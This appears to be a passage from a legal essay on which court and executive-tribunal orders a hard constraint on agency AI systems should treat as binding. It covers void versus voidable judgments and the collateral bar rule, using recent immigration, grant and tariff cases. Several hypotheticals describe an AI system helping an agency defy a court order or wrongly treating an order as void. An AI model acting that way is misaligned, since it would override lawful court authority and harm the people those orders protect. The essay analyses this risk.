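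Three weeks later, on April 4, Paula Xinis, a federal district judge in Maryland, ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return. On April 10 the Supreme Court, with no noted dissent, agreed that the removal had been illegal and that Xinis could require the government to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador. It told her to clarify "effectuate", which might have exceeded her authority, with due regard for the President's role in foreign affairs. Government lawyers then argued that facilitating meant only removing obstacles inside the United States, but a federal appeals court rejected that reading a week later. He came back in June to face criminal charges. A courts-only constraint would therefore not have prevented the flight, but it would have applied to the slow and disputed effort to bring him back.

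The immigration judge's order also had a weakness. In December 2025 Xinis found that the 2019 decision had barred deportation to one country but had never ordered Abrego Garcia's deportation, and she ordered ICE to release him. That night another immigration judge added a deportation order to the 2019 decision, calling the omission a clerical mistake. Xinis then temporarily barred ICE from detaining him again. An AI system that treated the amended decision as authoritative could have helped ICE defy her order.

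### The fight over bond hearings

At a bond hearing, an immigration judge decides whether a detained person can go free, usually after paying a deposit, while the deportation case continues. For decades, people whom ICE arrested inside the country could generally ask for one. In July 2025 the Trump administration reinterpreted a 1996 statute that treats anyone who is in the country without having been admitted as an "applicant for admission" and requires detention of certain applicants "seeking admission". The administration concluded that this requirement covered people who had crossed the border unlawfully many years earlier. Opponents replied that someone who has lived in Los Angeles for years is not "seeking admission". They added that Congress had recently required detention for some of these people if they were accused of crimes such as theft, which would have been pointless if the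 law already required detention for all of them.

The Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the administration's reading on September 5, 2025, in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. It held that immigration judges had no authority to consider bond for people who had entered without inspection. Because the decision was a published precedent, every immigration judge had to follow it.

Sunshine Sykes, a federal district judge in California, disagreed. The lead plaintiff in her case, Lazaro Maldonado Bautista, had no criminal record and had lived in Los Angeles for about four years when ICE arrested him. On December 18, 2025, Sykes entered final judgment for a nationwide class. She declared that its members were eligible for bond hearings and set aside the Homeland Security memo that introduced the policy. She did not set aside *Yajure Hurtado*, because the plaintiffs had not asked for that in their complaint,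 but she wrote that its interpretation was "no longer controlling".

Some immigration judges began granting bond. On January 13, 2026, Teresa Riley, the chief immigration judge, emailed all immigration judges to say that the ruling was "not a nationwide injunction" and that they should keep following *Yajure Hurtado*. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Practice Alert* (2026) quotes the email. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judge's Guidance Sets Up Race to Avoid Fifth Circuit* reported that the hearings then largely stopped. Riley may have exceeded her authority. A regulation lets the chief immigration judge set policy but not "direct the result" of a case assigned to another judge, and former officials quoted in an article reposted by IRTF Cleveland, a human rights group, thought her directives went beyond her role.

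Government lawyers defended the email by telling Sykes that Homeland Security had stopped relying on its own memo but did not set policy for immigration judges. Regulations required those judges to follow the Board, the lawyers said. By their argument, each agency was obeying the rules that applied to it, and nobody had to hold a hearing. Sykes asked how immigration judges could exercise independent judgment while their chief told them how to read the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pushes Justice Department on Mandatory Immigrant Detention*.

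Sykes rejected the government's argument on February 18 in her *Order Granting Plaintiff Petitioners’ Motion to Enforce Judgment* (2026). The agency that runs the immigration courts was a party to the case, so the judgment bound it as well as Homeland Security. She found that *Yajure Hurtado* merely repeated the interpretation she had already held unlawful. She also wrote that the government was choosing among its regulations, since others gave detained people a right to ask for bond. She counted more than 400 cases since December in which federal judges across the country had ruled for individual members of the class. This time she set *Yajure Hurtado* aside, and some immigration judges began granting bond again.

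Six weeks later, in *Maldonado Bautista v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended most of what Sykes had ordered. The panel thought the plaintiffs were really challenging their detention, which they had to do through habeas corpus petitions in the districts where the government held them, so Sykes had probably exceeded her jurisdiction by certifying a nationwide class. It also thought she had probably lacked power to set aside *Yajure Hurtado* while the case was on appeal, because doing so expanded her judgment. The panel did not decide who was right about the statute, and it left her December judgment in force within the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles.

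Most appeals courts have since agreed with Sykes on the statute. By September 10, 2026, all 11 numbered federal circuits had ruled, nine against the no-bond policy and two for it, as Manríquez (2026) reported in *Nine Straight*. A person ICE arrests in Baltimore can now get a bond hearing, but a person arrested in Houston cannot. The government has complained of "an unworkable patchwork", according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on October 1 to decide the question in the case of Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who, the authorities say, entered unlawfully two decades ago. His brief is not due until January 13, 2027, under the schedule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26-104* (2026), so the split will last into the new year.

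Suppose an AI system had been scheduling hearings at the immigration court in Adelanto, inside Sykes's district. A constraint that simply treated the Board's precedents as binding would have kept the system denying hearings after December 18, when a federal court had declared the denials unlawful. A court's ruling therefore has to outrank a tribunal's. But a constraint that covered only orders might not have helped, because Sykes's December judgment did not order any hearings. Congress has barred courts below the Supreme Court from issuing class-wide injunctions against the operation of these detention provisions, which is partly why the plaintiffs won a declaration rather than an injunction. Where Congress has barred such injunctions, a rule against disobeying orders protects only the detainees who bring their own cases.

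### Administrative law judges

Administrative law judges hear cases that a statute requires an agency to decide on a formal record. Most of them work for the Social Security Administration. Under 5 U.S.C. 557, the judge usually makes an "initial decision", which becomes the agency's decision if nobody appeals and the agency does not choose to review it. If the agency reviews the case, it has all the powers it would have had in making the initial decision, including the power to reject the judge's findings of fact.

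The decision's force therefore changes with time. When a Social Security judge awards disability benefits, the agency's Appeals Council has 60 days to review the case on its own initiative. After that, the agency can reopen the award only on limited grounds. Congress also ordinarily requires the agency to start paying disability insurance benefits in the meantime if it has made no final decision within 110 days of the judge's ruling. An AI system that processed payments would need the date of each ruling and a record of whether the Council had acted. An official's remark that the judge was wrong would not affect either.

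Administrative law judges have more protection from dismissal than immigration judges. Under 5 U.S.C. 7521, an agency can dismiss one only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause after a hearing. Three Supreme Court decisions have tied these judges and similar officials more closely to the President and the heads of agencies.

*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned how administrative law judges are appointed. One such judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The Court held that the judge was an officer of the United States and that the commissioners themselves, rather than their staff, should have appointed him. Lucia had objected in time, so he got a new hearing before a different judge. The Court did not invalidate every earlier decision by such judges, so an agency's AI system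 could not have relied on *Lucia* to ignore awards made by judges whose appointments had the same defect.

The Secretary of Commerce appoints the judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board without Senate confirmation. Congress had let these judges decide whether to cancel a patent, and no one else in the executive branch could review their decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed in this way could not make final decisions for the executive on their own, and it gave the Director of the Patent Office power to review the judges' decisions. *Arthrex* therefore limits Congress's power to make executive tribunals' decisions final. If a tribunal's judges lack Senate confirmation, the Constitution may require that a superior be able to change their decisions. This casts some doubt on the finality of decisions by the boards of contract appeals,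 whose members also lack Senate confirmation, though the Court did not address them.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated judging inside an agency as executive power. It distinguished this from the work of local judges in the District of Columbia and the territories, who exercise the judicial power of those places, not the President's executive power. The majority did not decide how its ruling applies to officials appointed by agency heads, and the Congressional Research Service said the ruling may affect administrative law judges.

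Those implications are not straightforward. The main objection to section 7521 had been that it gave judges two layers of protection. An agency could dismiss a judge only if a board found good cause, and the President could dismiss the board's members only for cause. The Justice Department said in February 2025 that it would no longer defend this arrangement. If *Slaughter* has ended the board members' protection, only the judges' own layer remains, and the objection is weaker. But a President who can dismiss the board's members can also more easily get the finding of good cause he wants.

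### The Merit Systems Protection Board

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees whom agencies have dismissed or punished. Under 5 U.S.C. 1204, it has the unusual power to order any federal agency or employee to comply with its decisions. It can also stop the pay of an official responsible for complying who fails to do so, unless the official holds a Senate-confirmed post. If an agency loses, only the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, can ask the Federal Circuit to review the decision on the government's behalf.

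In March 2025 the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the Department of Agriculture to reinstate nearly 6,000 recently hired employees for 45 days while an investigation continued. The department put them back on the payroll. An AI system running that payroll would have been subject to a clear order from a body Congress had authorised to issue it, and no department official could have cancelled the order. Judged by who can revise its decisions, the board is closer to a court than an immigration court is.

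But its independence is fragile, because *Slaughter* probably lets the President dismiss its members at will. Although a statute makes the board's orders binding, it also cannot decide appeals without a quorum, and it had none from January 2017 to March 2022.

### Executive Order 14215

Executive Order 14215, which President Trump issued on February 18, 2025, makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States unless the President or the Attorney General authorises it. The Attorney General's opinions already carried great weight inside the executive branch, and much of the order was aimed at commissions that had operated with some independence from the White House. The section that sets these rules has no exception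 for employees who judge cases.

The executive order adds little for immigration judges, because a statute already makes the Attorney General's rulings on questions of immigration law controlling. It could matter much more at the Merit Systems Protection Board, where agencies are parties. If the board had to accept the Attorney General's reading of the law in every case, one side would decide the legal questions. An executive order cannot repeal the statute that gives the board its powers, so there is a good argument that the order does not require this.

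The order governs how employees interpret the law and does not undo decisions that tribunals have already made, so an official who cites it to an AI system has not given the system a reason to ignore a tribunal's decision. If the Attorney General thinks the Board of Immigration Appeals has misread a statute, the regulations let the Attorney General take the case and say so in a published ruling. Until then the Board's decision stands, as *Accardi* requires. If the Attorney General disagrees with a board of contract appeals, the government has 120 days to appeal.

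### Whether the constraint should cover these tribunals

The main reason to include executive tribunals is to protect people like Abrego Garcia. Some of the most serious protections in federal law come from officials who are not judges in the constitutional sense, and an agency that ignores those protections can do irreversible harm before any court has heard of the case. The ability to sue is not an adequate safeguard, because many people in immigration detention have no lawyer, and the 400 rulings that Sykes counted went only to people who had managed to file a petition.

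The first argument against treating these tribunals' orders as binding on AI systems is that many people can lawfully change them. A hard constraint works best where the rule has few exceptions. A one-page form, an appeal, a new precedent or the Attorney General's personal intervention may suspend or override an immigration judge's release order. An AI system that missed any of these would obstruct officials who were following the law. It could also misread orders directed at individuals. ICE enforces an immigration judge's deportation order but can temporarily hold off, and an AI system should not treat that delay as disobedience.

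A less obvious danger is that the executive could exploit a rule requiring AI systems to obey immigration judges absolutely. Because the Attorney General appoints these judges and can overrule them, the rule would let the Attorney General issue commands that no other official could question. Immigration judges' independence is already in dispute. The administration dismissed dozens of them in 2025. *Lawyers accuse immigration courts of holding 'sham' bond hearings* (Solis, 2026) reports lawyers' claims that some of those who remained were setting bond at amounts once used only for criminals on international wanted lists. The Justice Department called the claims "baseless".

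These objections count against treating every executive tribunal like a court, but they are weaker for decisions that a statute makes final or that bring a statutory ban into effect. Nobody at the Department of Agriculture could lawfully cancel the Merit Systems Protection Board's order, and nobody at ICE could lawfully send Abrego Garcia to El Salvador because they thought the immigration judge was mistaken. A hard constraint could reasonably cover such decisions, as long as a court's ruling always prevails over them. A softer rule fits better when a decision is binding only because of a regulation. The system would follow the decision until someone showed it the stay, the appeal ruling or the Attorney General's order that had changed it. An official with a lawful reason to depart from the decision would normally have such a document, unlike one acting only on a superior's instruction.

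## Void and voidable orders

Even when an order plainly comes from a court, an official can tell an AI system that the order is void. A void order never had legal force, because the court lacked power over that kind of case or over the party, or gave the party no notice or chance to be heard. A voidable order comes from a court that had the power to issue it but made an error. It binds the parties until that court or a higher one sets it aside, and it binds them permanently if nobody asks a court to do so in time.

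Whether an order is void or voidable determines where the losing side can challenge it. The losing side can challenge a voidable order only by appealing or by returning to the court that issued it. In principle, it can challenge a void order in any court where someone relies on that order, even in a different lawsuit years later. Lawyers call this a collateral attack. An official who wants to disregard an order therefore has a reason to call it void, but most flawed orders are only voidable.

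### Power and correctness

In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Mississippi had to enforce a Missouri judgment even if the Missouri court had misunderstood Mississippi law. Two parties in Mississippi had speculated in cotton futures, which state law treated as illegal gambling, and an arbitrator ruled that one owed the other money. A Mississippi statute barred courts from enforcing such contracts. When the loser visited Missouri, the winner sued there, and the judge refused to hear evidence that the deal was illegal.

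Justice Holmes read the Mississippi statute as a rule about who should win, although it sounded like a limit on what courts could hear. He accepted that the two could be hard to tell apart in a statute's wording, but wrote that a limit on what courts can hear "goes to the power" of the court, and a rule about who should win "only to the duty." A court that has the power to hear a case therefore issues a binding judgment even if it fails in its duty.

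For much of the twentieth century, American courts called many kinds of rules "jurisdictional" without distinguishing between them, a practice the Supreme Court has since tried to stop. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), a creditor added a claim to a bankruptcy dispute after the deadline. The debtor noticed only after he had lost, and argued that he could still object because the deadline limited the court's jurisdiction. The justices unanimously disagreed, and said courts should reserve the word "jurisdictional" for rules about which classes of cases and which people a court has power over. Ordinary deadlines govern how parties present their claims, and a party who doesn't object in time loses the objection.

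*Arbaugh v. Y&H Corp.* (2006) extended this approach to a statute's coverage. Jenifer Arbaugh won $40,000 from her employer for sexual harassment. Two weeks after the trial, the employer argued for the first time that it had fewer than 15 employees, too few for the federal discrimination statute to apply. The Supreme Court ruled for Arbaugh, eight to none, holding that a limit on a statute's coverage restricts a court's jurisdiction only if Congress clearly says so. An official who argues that an order is void because the statute doesn't cover the agency's programme is usually mistaking a limit on the statute's coverage for a limit on the court's jurisdiction.

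### The grounds that make an order void

Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists reasons a federal court may reopen a final judgment, such as fraud or new evidence. Rule 60(b)(4) allows it when "the judgment is void". The leading case on what this means is *United Student Aid Funds, Inc. v. Espinosa* (2010), which involved a federal agency trying to collect a debt that a court had cancelled.

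Francisco Espinosa, who had borrowed $13,250 in federally guaranteed student loans, filed for bankruptcy in 1992. Federal law allowed the court to cancel this debt only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which he had to prove in a separate proceeding. He proposed instead to repay the principal and have the court cancel the interest. The lender, United Student Aid Funds, received the plan and filed a claim for $17,832.15, but did not object. The bankruptcy court approved the plan in 1993 without finding any hardship, and Espinosa finished paying in 1997. Three years later, the Department of Education tried to collect the interest. When Espinosa asked the bankruptcy court to stop it, the lender argued that the 1993 order was void.

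The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Espinosa. The bankruptcy court had erred by not finding hardship, which it had to do whether or not the lender objected. But it had jurisdiction over the bankruptcy, and the lender knew about the plan. According to *Supreme Court Decides United States Aid Funds, Inc. v. Espinosa*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, an order is void for this purpose only if the court lacked even "an arguable basis" for jurisdiction or violated a party's right to due process. The ABA Journal quotes Justice Thomas as saying that the rule is not "a license for litigants to sleep on their rights".

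Suppose the department had used an AI system to collect old loans. If the system had compared Espinosa's plan with the bankruptcy statute, it would have found a mistake. It could then have wrongly concluded that he still owed the interest.

*Espinosa* leaves three main grounds for calling a federal judgment void: the court had no arguable power over the kind of case, it had no power over the party, or it denied the party notice or an opportunity to be heard. A divorce granted by a federal district judge would be a clear example of the first. In *Peterson v. Jones* (2021), a federal appeals court said that a due process violation can make a judgment void only if the party was denied notice or an opportunity to be heard. An official who thinks a judge was biased or gave poor reasons therefore has to appeal.

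An error of law does not make a judgment void either. In *Triplett v. Joslin* (2007), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a federal prisoner's argument that a judgment against him was void because it rested on a legal error. A judgment is usually not void even if the court misread the statute that defines its own jurisdiction. The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, explained in *United States v. Lamberd* (2022) that such an error "is not equivalent to acting with total want of jurisdiction". The person challenging the judgment has to show that the court had no arguable basis for finding that it had jurisdiction.

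A court can also issue some binding orders in a case it has no power to decide. The plaintiffs in *Peterson* had accused judges and others of conspiring to take their property. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, then penalised the plaintiffs for a groundless motion and set further legal fees they would owe if they appealed. Years later they argued that the penalty order was void. The appeals court held that a judge can punish misconduct in a case even without jurisdiction to decide it, since otherwise nobody could punish abuses in cases that should never have been in federal court. So an AI system should not conclude that a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction voids every order in the case.

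### Why "void" does not mean "ignore at any time"

An agency risks contempt if it ignores an order because it has decided for itself that the order is void and never had legal force, sometimes even if the agency turns out to be right. It can also lose its chance to have a court declare the order void.

The Supreme Court confirmed the second point on January 20, 2026, in *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton*. Vista-Pro Automotive, a bankrupt company, claimed that Coney Island owed it $50,000 for unpaid invoices. Vista-Pro mailed the court papers but allegedly did not follow the rules for serving a company by mail. Coney Island never answered, so the bankruptcy court entered a default judgment against it in 2015. Vista-Pro's bankruptcy trustee wrote to Coney Island's chief executive in April 2016 to demand payment. Coney Island took no action in court until 2021, when a marshal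 seized money from its bank account. It then asked the bankruptcy court to set the judgment aside as void.

Rule 60(c)(1) requires a motion under Rule 60(b) to be made "within a reasonable time". At least seven federal appeals courts had not applied this limit to void judgments, reasoning that the passage of time cannot give a void judgment legal force. Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, held that the limit applies. The rule makes no exception for void judgments, although it sets a special one-year limit for motions based on mistake, new evidence or fraud.

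Alito answered that time doesn't cure most other legal errors either, yet the law still sets deadlines for correcting them. If a party could complain of a lack of jurisdiction at any time, it could also ignore the deadline for an appeal. He added that a "reasonable" time is flexible enough to protect someone who did not know about the case. A defendant who first hears of a default judgment when someone tries to collect on it might reasonably object only then. Coney Island had known about the judgment for about five years and did not claim that its delay was reasonable.

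All nine justices agreed that Coney Island should lose. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately because Alito had suggested that a reasonable time "may well be all that due process demands". Coney Island had expressly declined to make a constitutional argument, and the lower court had not considered one, so Sotomayor thought the majority should not have addressed the constitutional question.

The decision leaves some room for later challenges. The justices did not decide whether the faulty mailing made the judgment void, or what time limits apply to the few other ways Rule 60(d) preserves to escape a judgment. Under an older Supreme Court decision, which Alito discussed without overruling, a defendant may ignore a lawsuit in a court that has no power over it and challenge the default judgment when someone tries to enforce it elsewhere. A federal agency will rarely be able to use this option, because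 its lawyers normally appear in the case and argue.

*Challenging Void Judgments After Coney Island* (Blansky 2026) advises lawyers to think in terms of "months, not years" after a client learns of a judgment. Blansky is not neutral, having collected the judgment from Coney Island's bank account, but later practice supports the advice. In February 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two other southern states, rejected a motion filed about 15 months after the judgment and six months after the person challenging it learned of it. The court did not consider whether the judgment was void.

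Many orders that stop a federal agency are temporary, and for these the agency usually has a faster remedy than Rule 60(b). It can ask the judge to lift the order or ask a higher court for a stay, often within days. An official who says an order is void should be able to say whether the agency has asked a court to suspend it and how the court ruled.

### When a court's finding about its own power becomes binding

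Every court has to decide whether it has jurisdiction, and it can get this wrong. Until the late nineteenth century, another court could generally reconsider the question and treat the judgment as void. Since the 1930s, the Supreme Court has largely barred parties from reopening the question if they had a fair chance to argue it the first time.

In *Stoll v. Gottlieb* (1938), a bankruptcy court approved a company's reorganisation and cancelled another party's guarantee of the company's bonds, which it may not have had the power to do. A bondholder argued in the bankruptcy court that it lacked this power, and lost. Instead of appealing, he sued on the guarantee in an Illinois court. The Supreme Court held that he could not reargue jurisdiction, because there was no reason to expect the second decision to be "more satisfactory than the first".

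In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), an Arkansas drainage district had used a new federal statute to reduce its debts, and a federal court had approved the reduction. The Supreme Court later held the statute unconstitutional in another case. Bondholders who had known about the first proceeding but never objected then sued for the full amount. They lost because they could have challenged the statute at the time. So an official cannot treat a final judgment against an agency as void just because the Supreme Court has since struck down the statute behind it, and the agency has to ask the court for relief.

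The fullest statement of the rule is in *Durfee v. Duke* (1963), a dispute over land beside the Missouri River, which forms the boundary between Nebraska and Missouri. The boundary moves with the river when it shifts gradually, but stays where it was when the river suddenly cuts a new channel. The Durfees sued in Nebraska, whose courts had jurisdiction only if the land was in Nebraska, and their opponent argued that it was not. The Nebraska courts found that the river had moved suddenly, so the land was in Nebraska and belonged to the Durfees. Two months after losing her appeal, their opponent sued in Missouri over the same land.

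The case moved to a federal court, where the judge thought the land was in Missouri but considered himself bound by the Nebraska decision. The Supreme Court agreed that he was bound. It held that a later court may ask whether the first court had jurisdiction, but must accept the first court's answer once it finds that the parties "fully and fairly litigated" the question and the first court finally decided it. The Nebraska decision bound only the parties, and either state could still have disputed the boundary in the Supreme Court. Justice Black, concurring, left open what would happen to the Durfees' title if the states or the Supreme Court later placed the land in Missouri.

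The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the exceptions in section 12 of its *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*. Restatements are not law, but courts often follow them. A court's finding that it has jurisdiction should not bind the parties if the case was so plainly outside its power that hearing it was "a manifest abuse of authority", or if letting the judgment stand would "substantially infringe the authority of another tribunal or agency of government". Nor should it bind them if the court was unable to make an informed decision about its own jurisdiction and fairness requires a later chance to object.

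If courts read the exception for infringing an agency's authority broadly, an agency might cite it against almost any injunction, since every injunction limits what the agency can do. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan and three other states, read it more narrowly in *Commodities Export Co. v. U.S. Customs Service* (1992). A duty-free business had sued the Customs Service in a Michigan district court. While that case was pending, the Customs Service sued the business in the Court of International Trade, which decided that it alone had jurisdiction. The Sixth Circuit thought the question could have gone either way but treated the trade court's decision as binding on both sides. It was difficult to say that the trade court had substantially infringed the district court's authority when no one had yet settled which of them had power over such a dispute. The business had already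 appealed the trade court's decision, but the Sixth Circuit held that the decision remained binding during the appeal.

A jurisdictional defect that overturns one judgment on appeal does not necessarily void a related judgment that no one appealed. In a Kentucky bankruptcy, the court entered a $1,575,000 judgment that Nathan and Darrell Williams had agreed to, and it separately rejected another company's claims in the same lawsuit. That company appealed, and the higher courts ruled that the bankruptcy court had no jurisdiction over the lawsuit. The Williamses, who had not appealed, then asked the bankruptcy court to set aside the judgment against them. In *Spradlin v. Williams (In re Alma Energy, LLC)* (2014), Judge Joe Lee set it aside only in part, because he found that he had an arguable basis for jurisdiction over all but four of the claims against them when he entered it.

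Lee also explained the "arguable basis" test, under which later courts must accept the first court's finding that it had jurisdiction unless the finding was clearly wrong. The test does not give a court power over a case that Congress put outside its jurisdiction, and a judge who realises that jurisdiction is missing must still dismiss the case. An AI system that receives an order has even less reason than a later court to reopen the question, because it is not a court and it works for one of the parties.

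### Exceptions that protect the government

*Durfee* recognised that sovereign immunity and pre-emption can sometimes override the rule. Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from suits to which Congress has not consented. Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law or state courts' power.

The immunity exception comes from *United States v. U.S. Fidelity & Guaranty Co.* (1940). The federal government had claimed unpaid coal royalties from a bankrupt company on behalf of the Choctaw and Chickasaw nations. The company replied that the nations owed it more than it owed them, and the court awarded the company the difference. The government did not appeal, but it later sued the company's insurer, which relied on that award. The Supreme Court held the award void because Congress had not consented to it, and government lawyers could not consent for Congress by failing to object.

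The coal case is the best precedent for an official who wants to call an order against an agency void, but it seldom helps against an injunction. In 1976 Congress amended the Administrative Procedure Act to let people sue federal agencies for remedies other than money damages. The government often argues that a case falls outside the limits of that consent. But if the judge rejects the argument, the agency has had the hearing that the government never had in the coal case. *Durfee* noted that nobody had argued about jurisdiction in the first proceeding in either of the cases it cited as exceptions. It did not say that immunity can never matter once a court has ruled on it, so some doubt remains.

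The Supreme Court decided the pre-emption case, *Kalb v. Feuerstein* (1940), on the same day as *Chicot County*. During the Depression, Congress barred courts from continuing to foreclose on a farm once the farmer had sought protection in bankruptcy, unless the bankruptcy court agreed. A Wisconsin county court went ahead anyway, and the sheriff evicted a farmer named Ernest Kalb. Kalb had not appealed or asked either court for a stay, but the Supreme Court held that the foreclosure was void. Unlike the bondholders in *Chicot County*, who lost after staying silent, Kalb won, because Congress had intended to protect farmers who did not know they had to object.

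For an AI system, the *Kalb* exception is easier to apply than the immunity exception. It requires a statute that takes power away from a particular court after a particular event, such as the filing of a bankruptcy petition. The system could check whether and when someone filed the petition. The immunity exception can require a long legal argument about whether Congress has consented to the lawsuit.

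### Which federal court?

Recent disputes over cancelled grants show how hard it can be to predict whether a court has jurisdiction. In early 2025 the Department of Education cancelled most of its grants under two teacher-training programmes. Eight states sued in Boston, and on March 10 District Judge Myong Joun issued a temporary restraining order that restored the grants in those states. The federal appeals court there refused to suspend his order.

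The Supreme Court suspended Joun's order on April 4, in *Department of Education v. California*, by five votes to four. The majority thought Joun probably lacked jurisdiction. It largely accepted the same Tucker Act argument the government later made about the humanities grants, and said that Congress's consent to suits under the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover orders to pay money owed under a contract. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have left the order in place, and Kagan's dissent called the Court's reasoning "at the least underdeveloped, and very possibly wrong".

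*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided on August 21, concerned cancelled grants for medical research. William Young, another Boston judge, had set aside both the cancellations and the guidance that led to them. Four justices would have suspended his whole judgment, and four would have left it all in force. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on each part, so the Court suspended his ruling on the cancellations but not his ruling on the guidance, both by five to four. Roberts, in dissent, thought that if Young could rule on the guidance, he could also rule on the cancellations that followed from it. Under Barrett's approach, a researcher might have to challenge the guidance in a district court and then go to the Court of Federal Claims for the money.

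An official who correctly predicted both outcomes would still have had no right to ignore the judges' orders before the Supreme Court acted. Joun's order bound the Department of Education for 25 days. The Supreme Court suspended the orders because the government was likely to win on appeal, but it did not declare either one void. On August 21, an AI system at the National Institutes of Health would have had to stop treating the cancellations as set aside but continue treating the guidance as set aside.

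The Supreme Court's orders do not make Judge McMahon's judgment on the humanities grants void either. She considered the government's argument and gave reasons for rejecting it, and at least four justices had taken a similar view of the cancellations in the medical research case. It is hard to say that she lacked even an arguable basis for jurisdiction. If the Second Circuit disagrees with her, it can reverse her judgment for an ordinary mistake about jurisdiction, without applying that test.

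The tariff cases show even more clearly that a court's power to decide a case is distinct from whether it decides correctly. The Court of International Trade has exclusive jurisdiction over lawsuits against the United States arising from a law "providing for" tariffs. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency but never mentions tariffs. On May 28 the trade court ruled that it had jurisdiction and that the tariffs were unlawful. The next day Rudolph Contreras, a district judge in Washington, ruled against the tariffs in a suit by two educational toy companies. He reasoned that the statute did not authorise tariffs and so was not a law providing for them. The case therefore did not belong in the trade court, in his view.

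The Supreme Court decided both cases on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held, six to three, that the statute did not authorise the tariffs, and it upheld the ruling against them in the case from the trade court. Contreras had reached the same conclusion about the tariffs, but the Court told him to dismiss his case because he lacked jurisdiction.

The courts took almost nine months to settle which of the two May 2025 rulings came from a court with jurisdiction. A customs agency's AI system could have avoided that question at the time by following each order within its scope and checking for stays. Contreras had stayed his own order while the government appealed, and the Federal Circuit soon stayed the trade court's.

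### Orders that reach too far

A court with jurisdiction over a case can still order more than it should. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each blocked an executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. They barred the government from applying it to anyone in the country, not only to the plaintiffs. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions, but not to decide whether the executive order was constitutional.

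The Court ruled for the government, six to three. Justice Barrett wrote that universal injunctions probably exceed the remedial power that Congress gave the federal courts in 1789. The Court suspended the injunctions only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff entitled to sue. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that courts had long granted relief to people who were not parties to a case and that the ruling would let the government keep enforcing unlawful policies against anyone who had not sued.

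Nobody in *CASA* disputed that federal district courts can hear constitutional challenges to executive orders. The injunctions reached too far, and the government got them narrowed by asking a higher court. The Federal Circuit took the same approach in August 2025, when it agreed with the trade court, seven to four, that the tariffs were unlawful but told it to reconsider its nationwide injunction in light of *CASA*. Barrett's language about the limits of judicial power therefore does not show that a universal injunction is void outside the group that sued.

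Some limits on remedies are harder to classify. An immigration statute denies lower courts "jurisdiction or authority" to grant class-wide injunctions against certain detention rules. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this provision limits the relief a court can give but does not remove its power over the case. That makes it harder to argue that a forbidden class-wide injunction is void, but the Court did not have to decide whether an agency could treat one as void. An agency that receives such an injunction has a strong argument for an immediate stay. Until it gets a stay, its AI system should treat the injunction as binding.

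## The duty to obey before validity is settled

A court can punish someone for disobeying an order even if a higher court later finds that the order was wrong. Under the collateral bar rule, a person charged with criminal contempt generally cannot defend by arguing that the disobeyed order was invalid. The person can make that argument in an appeal or a request for a stay, but has to obey in the meantime. Most doubts about an order's validity therefore do not excuse an agency from obeying it when it arrives.

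### How the rule developed

In 1920 Kansas banned strikes in coal mining and other essential industries. A state trial court issued an injunction against a strike, and Alexander Howat, the president of the local miners' union, called one anyway. Howat argued that he was not in contempt because the strike ban was unconstitutional. In *Howat v. Kansas* (1922), the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the parties must obey an injunction from a court with power over such cases, "however erroneous the action of the court may be", until that court or a higher one reverses it. A year later, in a case brought against a meat-packing company, the Court held part of the same statute unconstitutional.

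Nobody in *Howat* doubted that the trial court could hear the case, but the earlier *United States v. Shipp* (1906) dealt with a court whose jurisdiction was in dispute. A Tennessee court had sentenced Ed Johnson, a Black man, to death for raping a white woman. The Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal from a federal judge's refusal to intervene and ordered a stay of execution. That night a mob took Johnson from the Chattanooga jail, which the sheriff had left almost unguarded, and lynched him. The federal government charged the sheriff, Joseph Shipp, and others with contempt of the Supreme Court. They argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because Johnson's case raised no real question of federal law.

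Justice Holmes accepted that people could sometimes disregard an order from a court without jurisdiction. But only the Supreme Court could decide whether it had jurisdiction over Johnson's appeal, and it had authority "from the necessity of the case" to keep things as they were until it decided. If a party could act on its own view in the meantime, the court might have nothing left to decide, as happened when Johnson died. In 1909 the Court found Shipp and five others guilty and sentenced Shipp to 90 days in jail.

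*United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) applied Holmes's reasoning to a federal trial judge's order. The government had taken over most of the country's soft-coal mines in 1946 to end a strike. That November the union's president, John L. Lewis, announced that he was ending the union's contract with the government, which miners took as a signal to stop work. A judge in Washington temporarily ordered Lewis to withdraw the announcement. He did not, and the miners walked out. Lewis pointed to the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which took away federal courts' jurisdiction to issue most injunctions in labour disputes. The judge fined him $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

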